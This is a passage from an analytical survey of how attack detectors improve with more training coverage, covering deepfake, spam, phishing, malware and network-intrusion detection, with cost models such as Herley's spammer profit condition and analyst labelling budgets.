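Training on more sources lowered the equal error rate, so the detector got better at ranking fakes above real speech. Adding more generators mainly raised accuracy at a fixed threshold and had an inconsistent effect on the equal error rate. In the ScaleDF results, by contrast, covering more methods improved the ranking too. In speech, part of the benefit of covering another generator may therefore come from moving fakes to the right side of the threshold, which a defender can sometimes do with less effort by recalibrating.

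A new detector was then trained on 12,000 hours of speech, with small groups of samples given more weight. An earlier detector, used for comparison, had been trained on 74,000 hours without such balancing. On fakes from nine commercial speech services, the larger version of the new detector caught 96.0% on average and the earlier one 86.3%, though the new one had fewer than half as many parameters. The earlier detector did much worse on one service, Qwen3, than its average suggests, catching only 39.9% of fakes where the new one caught 87.3%. The new training data also included recent generators, so balancing can't account for all of the improvement.

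*Scaling Laws in Model Fine-tuning for Audio DeepFake Detection* (ICML 2026) examined how model size and the amount of training data affect detection. Larger models learned from fewer samples and did better overall. Their advantage was much smaller on unseen speech generators and other languages, where gaps in error persisted even at the largest sizes. Like the ScaleDF results, this suggests that a larger model does little to make up for gaps in what the training data covers.

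For AI-written text, *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) kept the training set at 12,000 items while increasing the number of language-model families in it from two to five. With each increase, the detector improved on text from families left out of training. Since the amount of training data never changed, the gain must have come from the added variety. Five families are too few to say much about the exponent relating error to the number of families.

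### Changing the exponent or the constant

A better detector could lower the constant A or raise the exponent α. Lowering A reduces the error by the same factor at every level of coverage. At α = 0.375, halving A lets a defender reach any given target with 6.3 times fewer methods, but each further halving of the error still takes 6.3 times as many. Raising α makes each new family reduce the error by more. This benefit grows with coverage, so a higher exponent is more valuable over the long run.

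Some evidence suggests that detector design affects the slope. In *D³*'s experiments, the detector Patchfor was slightly less accurate than CNNDet when both were trained on one image generator. With eight generators, Patchfor reached 78.9% accuracy on the 12 unseen ones, while CNNDet reached only 69.9%. A lower constant alone can't make one curve cross another, so Patchfor must have gained more from each added generator. Similarly, in the text experiments, the new detector beat a standard model called BERT by 0.3% on text from an unseen family when trained on two families, and by 5.1% when trained on five.

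The range of coverage in both cases is small, and in the text study the researchers were testing their own detector. In *D³*, as the researchers added training generators, a detector called UFD got better on unseen generators but worse on one it had trained on from the start. A defender who worries mostly about familiar attacks might therefore not want to add more generators.

### A detector trained without deepfakes

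*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* trained its detector, BlenD, only on 25,000 real images and blends of them. BlenD's mean AUC over 15 datasets was 0.913, slightly above the 0.904 of the best earlier detector in the comparison, which was trained on deepfakes from FaceForensics++.

The last step in making many deepfakes is to paste a synthetic face into a real picture and blend the edges. According to the researchers, leading detectors rely mostly on traces of this blending. They tested this by adding blended images to the FaceForensics++ training data. The mean AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.911 when they labelled these images fake, and fell to 0.828 when they labelled them real. Because the blended images contain nothing AI-generated, the change of label should have made little difference if the detector had relied on other clues.

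In another test, the researchers brightened the face in real videos by 10% and left a sharp edge around it. One leading detector separated these from untouched videos almost perfectly, although no AI had been involved. A platform that uses such a detector could block ordinary photo edits.

BlenD can't be placed on the ScaleDF curve because it covers no collected methods and the formula is undefined at N = 0. Its AUC of 0.913 would correspond to about 190 methods on that curve. This comparison is rough because the test sets differ, and BlenD uses a larger model and averages its scores over 32 frames of each video. On the two benchmarks the studies share, Wang and colleagues' detector scored slightly higher on Celeb-DF V2 (0.915 against 0.900), while BlenD scored much higher on DeepFakeDetection (0.971 against 0.793). BlenD took 20 hours to train on one A100, a thousandth of the computing time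 used to generate ScaleDF's fakes.

For deepfakes with a blended edge, BlenD achieves a much lower error while needing almost no collected generation methods. That looks like a lower constant, but the researchers never retrained BlenD on a growing number of collected methods, so its exponent is unknown. The results also suggest that ScaleDF's 102 methods may amount to fewer distinct families for a detector, because many share the same final step.

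BlenD loses most of its advantage on fakes made without explicitly pasting a generated face back into the frame. Its AUC was 0.980 on Diff2Lip, which includes this step, but 0.623 on MEMO and a barely-better-than-chance 0.550 on LivePortrait, which don't. The researchers note that generative tools are moving towards fully synthetic images, so BlenD will probably catch a smaller share of fakes over time.

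They got their best result by averaging BlenD's output with that of FS-VFM, a detector that depends much less on blending. Together the two reached a mean AUC of 0.940, against 0.913 and 0.900 separately. Running both takes some extra computation, but the defender doesn't have to collect examples from any new generation method.

### Adding methods without balancing them

The model in *Venus-DeFakerOne* got worse at detecting deepfakes after its developers at Ant Group added ScaleDF's images to the training data, although the ScaleDF curve predicts fewer errors as more methods are covered. ScaleDF's images made up about 86% of the enlarged deepfake training set. The developers suggest three possible causes: the new images differed from those in the benchmarks, many were redundant, or they dominated the training data. They did not test these causes separately.

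Their later experiments support an explanation involving the mix of data. The model also has to detect AI-generated images, forged documents and edited photographs. Adding more edited photographs improved detection of those by about 16.5%, but made the model worse at detecting forged documents and deepfakes. The developers then added documents and AI-generated images to restore the balance. This improved performance on documents by about 6.0% and on AI-generated images by about 5.9%, and slightly improved deepfake detection.

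The type of manipulation also mattered more than the subject of the picture. Adding AI-generated images and documents to a training set of edited photographs lowered average performance on edited photographs by 1.6%, but raised performance on AutoSplice, one of the edited-photograph benchmarks, by 20.4%. The developers explain such gains by saying that some of these edits involve AI generation and so leave similar traces.

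None of this gives a new exponent or constant, because the developers compared two training sets that differed in size, mix and number of methods. Wang and colleagues changed the number of methods and kept the rest of the procedure fixed.

Adding data also hurt speech detection in places. When the speech researchers went from six pooled datasets to eight, the average equal error rate fell from 6.5% to 4.4%, but on one benchmark it rose from 12.6% to 16.2%. To limit the damage, they then pooled 12 datasets and capped the number of samples from each combination of source and generator. With a cap of 500, they used about 3% of the 6,400 hours available and got an average equal error rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.3% for the whole pool. Raising the cap to 2,500 brought a small further gain, and raising it to 12,500 brought none.

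Capping the number of images per method also reduces the compute needed to add each method. ScaleDF has about 120,000 training images for each method that produces still images, but training on a tenth of its fakes gave almost the same AUC. A defender who generated 12,000 images per method would need only about 20 GPU-hours for each, and could use the rest of the budget to find methods that differ from those already covered.

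## Spam filtering: continual retraining and the spammer's profit margin

Email providers mostly have to learn from spam as it arrives, whereas deepfake researchers can run the attackers' tools and build a training set in advance. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication sent to indiscriminate targets "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". Spam in this sense has to get past filters, so spammers keep changing their messages. Most of these changes produce variants, which cost almost nothing to make.

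### The filtering loop

A typical filter handles one message at a time:

1. The filter scores the message, using its text, built-in rules, statistics from earlier messages and outside sources such as lists of known spam senders.
2. If the score is above the threshold, the filter moves the message to a quarantine folder. Otherwise it delivers the message to the inbox.
3. The user reads the inbox and may report any spam that got through. The user may also search the quarantine for legitimate mail and report that.
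4. The filter updates its statistics with the corrected label before it scores the next message.

Some filters update after every message and others only after a mistake. If an update takes a lot of computation, the provider may collect corrections and retrain periodically.

Email users label messages for free, whereas antivirus companies pay analysts for many of their labels. But users rarely or never check the quarantine, so they report missed spam more reliably than wrongly blocked mail. They also disagree about what counts as spam, for perhaps as many as 3% of messages according to Cormack. A filter that serves many users therefore can't satisfy all of them, however much data it has.

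### Eight months of one person's email

Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, tested continual retraining on all 49,086 emails that one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, about 82% of which were spam. They compared eleven configurations of six open-source filters on the messages in their original order. Most of the filters received the correct label immediately after classifying each message, which is better feedback than a real user gives.

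One of the filters, SpamAssassin, combines hand-written rules with a component that learns. Running it in several configurations showed what each part contributed:

| SpamAssassin configuration | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 9.49% | 0.19% |
| Rules and learning, no user corrections | 7.49% | 0.07% |
| Learning only, with corrections | 2.10% | 0.17% |
| Rules and learning, with corrections | 1.51% | 0.07% |

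Corrections cut the miss rate by four fifths without blocking more legitimate mail. The best configuration let through 605 spam messages in eight months, about two and a half a day, so keeping it up to date took the user very little work. Fixed rules alone would have let through about 16 a day.

Cormack and Lynam also estimated how each filter's miss rate changed over the eight months. They fitted this curve:

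ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · n

Here p is the miss rate, n is the number of messages processed, and a and b are constants. If b is negative, every further message reduces the odds of a miss by the same percentage.

| Filter | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, fixed rules only | 7.73% | 11.37% |
| SpamAssassin, learning only | 2.51% | 1.74% |
| Bogofilter | 7.95% | 5.50% |
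| SpamBayes | 5.91% | 5.82% |
| SpamProbe | 1.29% | 0.81% |
| CRM114 | 1.90% | 0.45% |
| DSPAM | 7.02% | 0.23% |

The fixed rules never changed, so their rising miss rate shows that the spam was getting harder to catch. At that pace, the odds of a miss would double in about 13 months (calculated here from the paper's figures). None of the learning filters got worse over the same period, and most improved. These results suggest that the common belief Cormack mentions, that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them, is true of fixed rules at most, and even those declined over months rather than days.

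DSPAM and CRM114 had the lowest final miss rates partly because they accepted more false alarms. Over the whole test, DSPAM wrongly blocked 1.28% of legitimate mail and CRM114 blocked 3.26%, compared with 0.17% for SpamAssassin's learning component. They also had the lowest AUCs of the learning filters, so they were worse overall at separating spam from legitimate mail.

These curves don't provide an exponent to compare with the 0.375 for deepfakes, because n counts messages, not attack families. The spam curves also have a different shape, since each halving of the error takes roughly the same number of new messages, whereas under a power law it takes a multiple of the data already collected. The same kind of calculation from the published figures puts that number at about 10,000 for DSPAM and 90,000 for SpamAssassin's learning component. One mailbox over eight months is too little evidence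 to show which shape would hold in the long run.

Two sudden bursts of messages were the closest thing to new families in this data. The first, around the 6,000th message, came from an email virus. The second, around the 17,000th, consisted of rejection notices for spam that someone else had sent in the recipient's name. The fixed rules missed far more messages during both bursts. SpamAssassin's self-training versions, which got no corrections from the user, did worse after the first burst but then improved steadily despite the second.

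A burst can also do damage even when the filter classifies it correctly. During the Sobig virus outbreak of 2003, Cormack's own filter quarantined the infected messages, but they came to more than 5 GB a day and filled the disk, so legitimate mail went undelivered.

### What happens when a filter stops learning

More recent studies have measured concept drift, the change over time that makes a classifier's training data out of date. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) trained five conventional classifiers on a text-message dataset released in 2012. The classifiers missed between 0.13% and 5.36% of the spam in held-out messages from that dataset, but between 70.8% and 92.8% of spam that people had reported between 2020 and 2023. The paper reports identical results for two of the five, which may be an error, but the other three also missed most of the newer spam. The old and new messages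 came from different collections, so time may not explain the whole difference.

Mixtral, a language model that the team fine-tuned on the same old dataset, did much better, missing 18.9% of the new spam. Adding five recent spam messages to its instructions cut that to 7.2% and raised its false-positive rate only from 0.3% to 0.5%. So a few labeled examples can make up for much of a decade's drift if the underlying model is good enough, but a defender would have to pay to run a far larger model on every message.

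The researchers chose those five messages to be representative, and the choice of examples can greatly affect results. In a separate test without fine-tuning, ten random spam examples raised GPT-4's miss rate from 14.3% to 25.1%. Ten examples chosen to address its earlier mistakes lowered it to 7.1% on a smaller test set. A defender facing a new campaign may not yet know which examples are representative.

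Phishing filters also become outdated. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, used about 10,000 phishing and legitimate web addresses from each of four datasets dating from 2016 to 2024. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on one year's addresses and tested it on later ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Phishing caught | Legitimate addresses flagged |
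|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2019 | 2024 | 68.1% | 19.7% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

The detection rate of the classifier trained on 2016 data recovered in 2021, but the classifier also flagged far more legitimate addresses that year. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate is a rough measure of how well it separates the two groups. This difference was about 76 percentage points on 2016 data and between 32 and 38 in all three later years, so most of the decline had happened by 2019.

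Newer training data improved detection, but not in proportion to how recent it was. On the 2024 addresses, replacing 2016 training data with 2019 data raised detection by 11 points, and using 2021 data instead added less than one more. Since the datasets come from different repositories, some of these differences may reflect collection methods.

Fernando and Komninos also tried to correct for drift without retraining the classifier by checking whether each address resembled known phishing or known legitimate addresses. With this check, the 2016 classifier caught 74% to 75% of phishing in all three later years. It raised fewer false alarms but still flagged at least 9% of legitimate addresses, which is far too many for an email filter to block messages on this evidence alone.

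Updating may not fully make up for a change of tactics, either. *EvoMail* (2025) describes a detector that trains against simulated attacks and keeps a memory of its failures. Its developers tested it on 60,000 artificial emails in three phases, from simple templates to AI-written phishing. They trained each detector on the first phase, then updated it on the next two without reusing earlier data.

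EvoMail's AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.917 across the three phases, and the AUC of BERT, a standard model, fell from 0.951 to 0.881. EvoMail's developers emphasise its smaller drop, but its error (1 − AUC) grew almost as fast in relative terms, by a factor of 2.3 compared with 2.4 for BERT. EvoMail had the lower error throughout. Because the developers designed the phases, the results don't show how quickly real spammers change tactics.

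### What a message has to earn

Retraining helps filters keep up with variants, but even a good filter misses some spam, and a spammer can always send more. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the need to make a profit limits attackers. To profit, an attacker needs an average gain greater than the average cost, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

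For spam, the condition can be written as:

m · r · v > c

A spammer loses money when m is below c/(r · v), where m is the share of messages that get past the filter, r is the share of those that lead to a sale, v is the spammer's income per sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. A filter can therefore make spam unprofitable without stopping all of it, and sending more messages then only increases the spammer's loss.

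Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a million messages costs $10 and that a million messages reaching inboxes earn $1,000. The spammer breaks even when 1% get through. If sending becomes ten times cheaper, the break-even point falls to 0.1%. On a power law with α = 0.5, a defender would need 100 times the coverage to cut the share of unseen families getting through from 1% to 0.1%. Making spam cheaper to write doesn't have this effect by itself, because the spammer still has to pay for computers, web addresses and a way to collect money.

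Researchers measured spammers' income in 2008 by infiltrating Storm, a large network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They redirected links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, about 348 million messages produced 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total. That is one attempted purchase per 12 million messages, or about $8 per million messages.

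The reported market price for sending spam was then just under $80 per million messages, so anyone who paid it would have lost money on this campaign. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay that price. They estimated the whole network's sales at about $3.5 million a year, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on 28 sales in one campaign.

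Filters were a large part of the reason so few messages led to a sale. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the pharmacy messages. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one in 14,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

Many mail servers refused messages because of the computer that sent them. Of the hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Of those added to the list after they began sending, half were added within an hour and a half. Rewording the message doesn't help a spammer whose computer is blacklisted, so blocking senders as well as text made spammers replace their computers, which costs money.

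Even successful spammers shared a fairly small pool of income. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues studied the shops that spam advertises, whose sales pay for the spam. According to Herley, they estimated the worldwide revenue of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year.

### The banks behind the shops

A later study looked for the parts of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. The researchers followed links in spam emails to the shops, bought goods with prepaid cards, and traced who hosted the websites and who processed the payments.

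Spammers could replace web addresses and hosting more easily than banks. An address could cost less than a dollar in bulk, and moving to a new host was quick. The researchers got payment records for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Weighted by the amount of spam, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. The researchers found no provider that would open a new merchant account in less than five days, and setting one up directly with a bank could take weeks.

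The researchers placed more orders over the following four months and found that many of the shops had changed banks. Most of these had moved to another bank in the same small group, but three pharmacy businesses had moved to the only new bank to appear. The researchers proposed that card issuers in Western countries refuse payments to these banks for certain types of goods. They expected that issuers could block a bank faster than a spammer could find another.

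The study did not test this proposal, so it shows that spammers had a weak point but not how much spam would fall if someone exploited it. These studies also don't separate the effects of filters, blacklists and payment controls. In the inequality, filters and blacklists lower m, blacklists also raise c, and payment controls lower v, so a defender who can change all three variables can rely less on the classifier.

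### Attacks on chosen victims

Spam is what Herley calls a scalable attack, meaning that reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Fraud that requires research on each victim doesn't scale like this. The attacker also has a classification problem, because most people either won't fall for the fraud or don't have money the attacker can get at.

If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Herley argues that signs this reliable are hard to find, which protects most people from such attacks even if their defences are poor.

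AI could weaken this protection by doing the research and writing. If the cost per victim fell by 90%, the attacker would need only one success in 200, and the sign would need to be only 50 times more common. Personalised phishing could then become profitable against many people who are not worth targeting today. This is an inference from the model, and none of these studies measured it.

### Attackers who need one success

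Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money. If the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero, the profit condition no longer rules out any attacks, and the defender must again block every one. Herley also notes that attackers with other motives have often achieved their goal once they gain access, so they don't have to turn that access into money.

The same inequality shows how much harder this makes the defender's job. Suppose a success is worth $100,000 to an attacker and each attempt costs $1 (again invented numbers). To make attacks unprofitable, the defender must let through fewer than one attempt in 100,000, whereas a miss rate just under 1% was enough to make the spammer in the earlier example give up.

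If each attempt has an independent chance m of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

If a classifier misses 1% of attacks, an attacker needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and if it misses 0.1%, about 3,000. Cutting the miss rate by 90% makes the attack ten times more expensive, but a patient attacker whose attempts are cheap will still succeed.

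Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one variant will probably block most others in the same family. The attacker then needs a new family, so the cost of new families matters more here than the cost of variants. Defenders can also respond to repeated failed attempts, as they did with the blacklists that cut off computers soon after those computers began sending spam.

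Some people who misuse language models need to make a profit, as spammers do. If a fraudster uses a model to write scam messages, a safeguard that only raises the fraudster's costs may be enough. When an attacker needs only one harmful answer, the developer has to measure how many attempts or hours of work it takes to get it.

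## Malware and network intrusion: detecting families the system has never seen

Antivirus companies, like email providers, deal mostly with variants. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Google counted 714 new malware families in 2025, which is about two a day, or one for every 250,000 of Kaspersky's files. The two companies count different things, so the ratio shows only the rough scale.

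In the data behind *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of malware detectors, 72% to 74% of the families in the 2025 test set already appeared in the 2024 training data. Those families accounted for 95% to 97% of the labelled samples. New families made up about a quarter of the families but only 3% to 5% of the samples, so on average each had roughly a tenth as many samples as a known family.

In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 1% of malware files from known families and 50% of those from new ones. If new families make up 4% of the malware files, the overall miss rate is only about 3%, but about two thirds of the missed files come from new families.

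### An experiment with 670 families

To study new families separately, researchers need a training set that a few large families don't dominate. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, set out to collect 100 files from each of 1,000 families. They monitored VirusTotal on 82 days between August 2021 and March 2022 and checked more than 44 million reports. Of the 13,894 families they found, only 780 had at least 100 files, and 670 remained after they removed files that their tools couldn't analyse or that did nothing when run.

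When the team fetched new antivirus labels 54 days after collection ended, 9.7% of the files were assigned to a different family.

The team then trained random forests to separate malware from harmless software, using static features, which describe a file's contents and are collected without running it, and dynamic features, which describe what the program does in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The data for each round included 24 or 25 files from every family and as many harmless files as malware files in total.

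To test unseen families, the team used 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families. The table shows the miss rates, along with false-positive rates calculated here from the published precision and recall.

| Evidence used | Missed, known families | Missed, unseen families | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 4.3% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Dynamic | 10.8% | 10.2% | 3.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

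The static classifier missed more than four times as much malware when the family was new, while the dynamic classifier did about equally well on new and known families. One explanation is that static features often work like a signature of a particular file, whereas different families may behave similarly once they run. For a defender worried about new families, the dynamic classifier is clearly better, even though it looks worse in an ordinary test.

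None of these classifiers could filter files on its own. They flagged about 4% of harmless files, while many malware detection tasks allow only 0.1%. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless files but raise every miss rate in the table.

### More families, and more files from each

Dambra and colleagues also varied the number of training families from 70 to 670. Accuracy on unseen families improved as the number grew, whichever features the classifier used. They plotted this relationship but did not fit a curve to it, and they gave exact figures only for the full 670 families. The study therefore doesn't establish a power law or provide an exponent to compare with the 0.375 for deepfakes.

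In the plot, the dynamic classifier did worse than the static one on unseen families when there were few training families, but better when there were enough. As with the crossing between image detectors in *D³*, this means that the dynamic classifier gained more from each added family, at least over this range.

Collecting enough families to make a large difference would be hard. Even with an exponent of 1, far more favourable than any Wang and colleagues found for deepfakes, halving the 9.2% miss rate would take 1,340 equally well-sampled families. The malware team had failed to find 1,000 families with 100 files each. A defender could accept fewer files per family, since the classifier used only about 25 from each, but another of the team's experiments suggests there is a limit to how few will do.

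In that experiment, the team kept all 670 families but copied the uneven family sizes of an existing dataset, in which 29% of families have only one file. When the test files had the same uneven mix, the classifier using both static and dynamic evidence did only slightly worse than with equal family sizes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.948 to 0.940. On unseen families, the uneven sizes raised its miss rate from 9.2% to 36.3%, the static classifier's from 18.5% to 34.7%, and the dynamic classifier's from 10.2% to 14.5%.

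Both training sets cover 670 families, so a formula based only on N would predict the same error for both. Uneven sizes may not explain the whole difference, because the uneven set also had far less malware (4,821 files against 16,611) and the same number of harmless files. That imbalance makes a classifier more likely to label a file harmless, which a defender could partly correct by moving the threshold. Still, a defender who adds a single file from a new family shouldn't count that family as fully covered.

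Averages also hide families that a detector misses completely, and an attacker who can choose between families would choose one of those. The dynamic classifier was perfect on 465 of the 670 known families, compared with 242 for the static classifier. But it caught nothing from at least ten families, while the static classifier caught 40% of the files even in its worst family.

### What it costs to run every file

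Dynamic analysis takes much more computing than static analysis. Dambra and colleagues ran each file for up to five minutes on a virtual machine with two processors. At five minutes each, 500,000 files a day would keep about 1,700 virtual machines busy around the clock. Those 500,000 are only Kaspersky's malicious files, and a company would also have to run many harmless ones.

In more than half of the families, the sandbox also recorded no values for some of the most useful kinds of behaviour in an average of 77% of the files. These missing values made it harder to tell families apart, but had no significant effect on telling malware from harmless software.

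The team concludes that static features are enough for sorting malware into known families, but that combining static and dynamic features is probably better for deciding whether a file is malicious. A company could save money by running only the files that its static classifier labels with low confidence. This would miss any new malware that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence, so its success depends on how often new families get low-confidence labels.

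### Choosing which files analysts label

Once a detector is in use, its owner has to keep it current. The usual upkeep loop has four steps:

1. Software compares new files with older ones and signals when they have changed enough to suggest concept drift.
2. The detector picks out the new files that it finds most uncertain or unfamiliar.
3. Analysts examine these files and label them.
4. Engineers retrain the detector on the new labels, usually together with some older data so that it doesn't forget earlier malware.

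The second step matters because analysts can examine only a tiny share of the files. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta et al., 2026) cites an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 samples a day. At that pace, Kaspersky would need 6,250 analysts to review all of its malicious files. Choosing files at random would also waste most of the analysts' time. If new families make up 3% to 5% of malware, as in *PhantomCall*'s data, only about 8 to 13 of 250 randomly chosen malicious files would come from new families.

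A classifier's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to which files come from new families. When Dambra and colleagues gave files from unseen families to a classifier trained to name the family, its predictions were much less certain. Selecting files by uncertainty could still miss a file from a new family that closely resembles a known one.

Amalapuram and colleagues' method, SEED, reduces the need for labels in two ways. In the first months, it matches each unlabelled file with a similar labelled one and trains the detector to represent the two similarly. In later months, it measures how far each new file is from what the detector has learned and sends the most unfamiliar files to an analyst.

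The team tested this on one dataset of Windows malware and two of Android malware. They labelled 20% of the files from the first months, then allowed 50 to 250 new labels a month. The table shows how well SEED detected malware in the later months, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve over time, where 1 is perfect. The analyst-days column assumes 80 files a day.

| New labels a month | Analyst-days a month | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) | APIGraph (Android) |
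|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.938 |
| 250 | 3.1 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.944 |

Five times as many labels reduced the error (1 minus the score) by 34% on APIGraph, 24% on AndroZoo and only 8% on BODMAS. The BODMAS reduction is well within the variation between the team's three runs. The two-point formula gives exponents of about 0.26, 0.17 and 0.05, respectively. At AndroZoo's exponent, halving the error would take about 56 times as many labels per month, or 2,800 instead of 50.

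These exponents are for the number of labels bought each month, not the number of families covered. The test also included all malware from the later months. Much of it probably came from known families, so a method could do well on this test and still miss most new families.

The value of extra labels also depends on the method. HCL, an earlier method, started with labels for every file in the initial months. On AndroZoo, its score rose from 0.807 with 50 new labels a month to 0.907 with 250, which cut its error by about half. SEED scored higher than HCL at the smallest labelling budget but lower at the largest. HCL depended heavily on its initial labels. When only 20% of the initial files were labelled, its score with 50 new labels a month fell to 0.536.

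On BODMAS, HCL gained nothing from a larger monthly budget either. SEED gained more from labelling more of the initial data than from adding monthly labels. With 50 new labels a month, raising the labelled share of the initial data from 5% to 20% increased its score from 0.718 to 0.793. Increasing the monthly labels to 250 then raised the score only to 0.810. On AndroZoo, the initial share made almost no difference, so there is no general rule about which labels to add first.

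Labeling takes little analyst time at this scale, since even 250 labels a month take one person about three days. A large antivirus company could label many times that number. But most of the extra labels barely improve the detector. On AndroZoo, a standard method that received the correct label for every file in every month reached only 0.938, so some error remained.

Some labels also turn out to be wrong. SEED waits for a fixed period before storing new samples for retraining, which gives their labels time to settle. The relabelling in Dambra and colleagues' data suggests this is a sensible precaution.

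### How often to retrain

A defender can retrain on a fixed schedule or only when the data seem to have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, using 23,190 Android malware files from five families. They sorted each family's files by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing.

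Their best drift detector learns what typical files in one batch look like, then counts how many files in the next batch fall outside that pattern. If the ratio of unusual to usual files changes by more than a set amount, the detector signals drift and the classifier is due for retraining. Detecting drift this way needs no labels.

The table gives the results for a small neural network, which was the most accurate of the four classifiers when retrained regularly. The figures for the drift detectors are for an intermediate setting that balances accuracy against the number of retrainings.

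| Retraining policy | Error | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 17.5% | All |
| Retrain on every batch | 3.3% | None |
| Retrain on drift, best detector | 5.1% | About 65% |
| Retrain on drift, clustering method | 5.2% | About 58% |
| Retrain on drift, statistical test | 6.2% | About 69% |

With the best drift detector, the classifier got 87% of the benefit of constant retraining from about a third of the work. Berruz Chungata and colleagues correctly describe its accuracy as within 1.9% of that with constant retraining, but this gap means about 54% more errors. Whether the reduced work justifies the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does compared with the work a retraining takes.

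Retraining mattered more than the choice of classifier. The worst of the four classifiers was 93.3% accurate when the team retrained it on every batch, while the best was 84.2% accurate when they never retrained it.

Retraining less often also means fewer files to label. The five families filled 461 batches, so training on every batch used 13,830 files from them. At 80 files a day, one analyst would need about 173 working days to label those files. Retraining on a third as many batches would cut that to about 60 days. The work needed little computing power, and the team ran everything without graphics processors.

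These results may not hold for a working antivirus product. The classifiers had to tell malware families apart, not separate malware from harmless software, and the data end in 2020. The researchers also chose each model's settings using the same files they then tested it on. They argue that this affects all the policies alike, so the differences between policies remain informative. However, constant retraining uses models adjusted to every batch, while never retraining uses one adjusted only to the first, which probably makes retraining look somewhat better than it is.

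A more basic limitation is that each drift detector monitored a single large family. In a real stream of files from thousands of families, a new family that made up one file in a thousand would hardly change the share of unusual files. Such a detector can show when familiar malware has evolved, but it could easily miss a small new family.

### New types of network intrusion

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or activity on an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. It may use rules, a trained classifier or both. Its recall, the share of attacks it catches, can fall much further on new attack types than the malware classifiers' recall did.

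In a November 2026 study, tuned detection rules caught 85% of attacks, but only 22% when the attack types were written after the tuning. One detector in SwarmReconGuard (October 2026) caught all of the known attack strategies but only 3% of the unseen ones. Perfect detection of known attacks is therefore almost no evidence of how well a system will detect new ones.

One possible reason for the difference from malware is that new malware families often reuse old code and techniques, so they may not be entirely new to a classifier. An attack type that someone writes after the rules are final may have less in common with earlier types.

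These figures also show how detection could fall if new types became easy to make. If new types make up 4% of attacks, rules with a recall of 0.85 on old types and 0.22 on new ones catch 82% overall. If new types rise to 40% of attacks, the same rules catch only 60%, even though attackers have found no better way to evade them.

Two other systems, GenTI and Jev-IDS, have done better on unseen attacks, but with more false positives. Because nearly all network activity is harmless, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks 10 million connections a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing them would take 125 analysts if each handled 80 a day. At 1%, it would take 1,250 analysts. A detector that catches more new attacks but has a higher false-positive rate may therefore cost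 too much to staff, or analysts may start to ignore its alarms.

### Limiting the number of detectable actions

Whetstones (August 2026) uses a behavioural test whose result depends on how many detectable actions an attacker takes, however they are spaced. Many simpler alarms depend on the rate of suspicious actions, so an attacker can avoid them by slowing down. Waiting has little downside for an attacker, especially an automated one.

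As a simplified example, suppose an ordinary user does something suspicious once a month on average, at random times. An alarm that goes off at the seventh suspicious action in a calendar month would wrongly flag about one ordinary user in 12,000 each month. But an attacker who spreads out suspicious actions could take six every month, or 72 a year, without setting it off.

Now suppose the defender counts suspicious actions over the whole year and sets the alarm at 28. This would wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 18,000 a year, and the attacker could take at most 27 suspicious actions in that time without triggering the alarm. That is more than 60% fewer than before, and there are fewer false alarms too. But the defender has to keep records for longer, and an attacker in a hurry could take more actions in a single month than before. Using both limits together would prevent that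 but cause a few more false alarms.

The defender needs data on ordinary users to set such a limit, but no samples of the new attack. Inventing a new family doesn't help an attacker pass this test if the attack still requires the same number of detectable actions. It does help if the new technique replaces those actions with ones the defender doesn't count, or needs so few of them that the attack ends before the count reaches the limit.

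## Training language models to resist attacks: compute spent by each side

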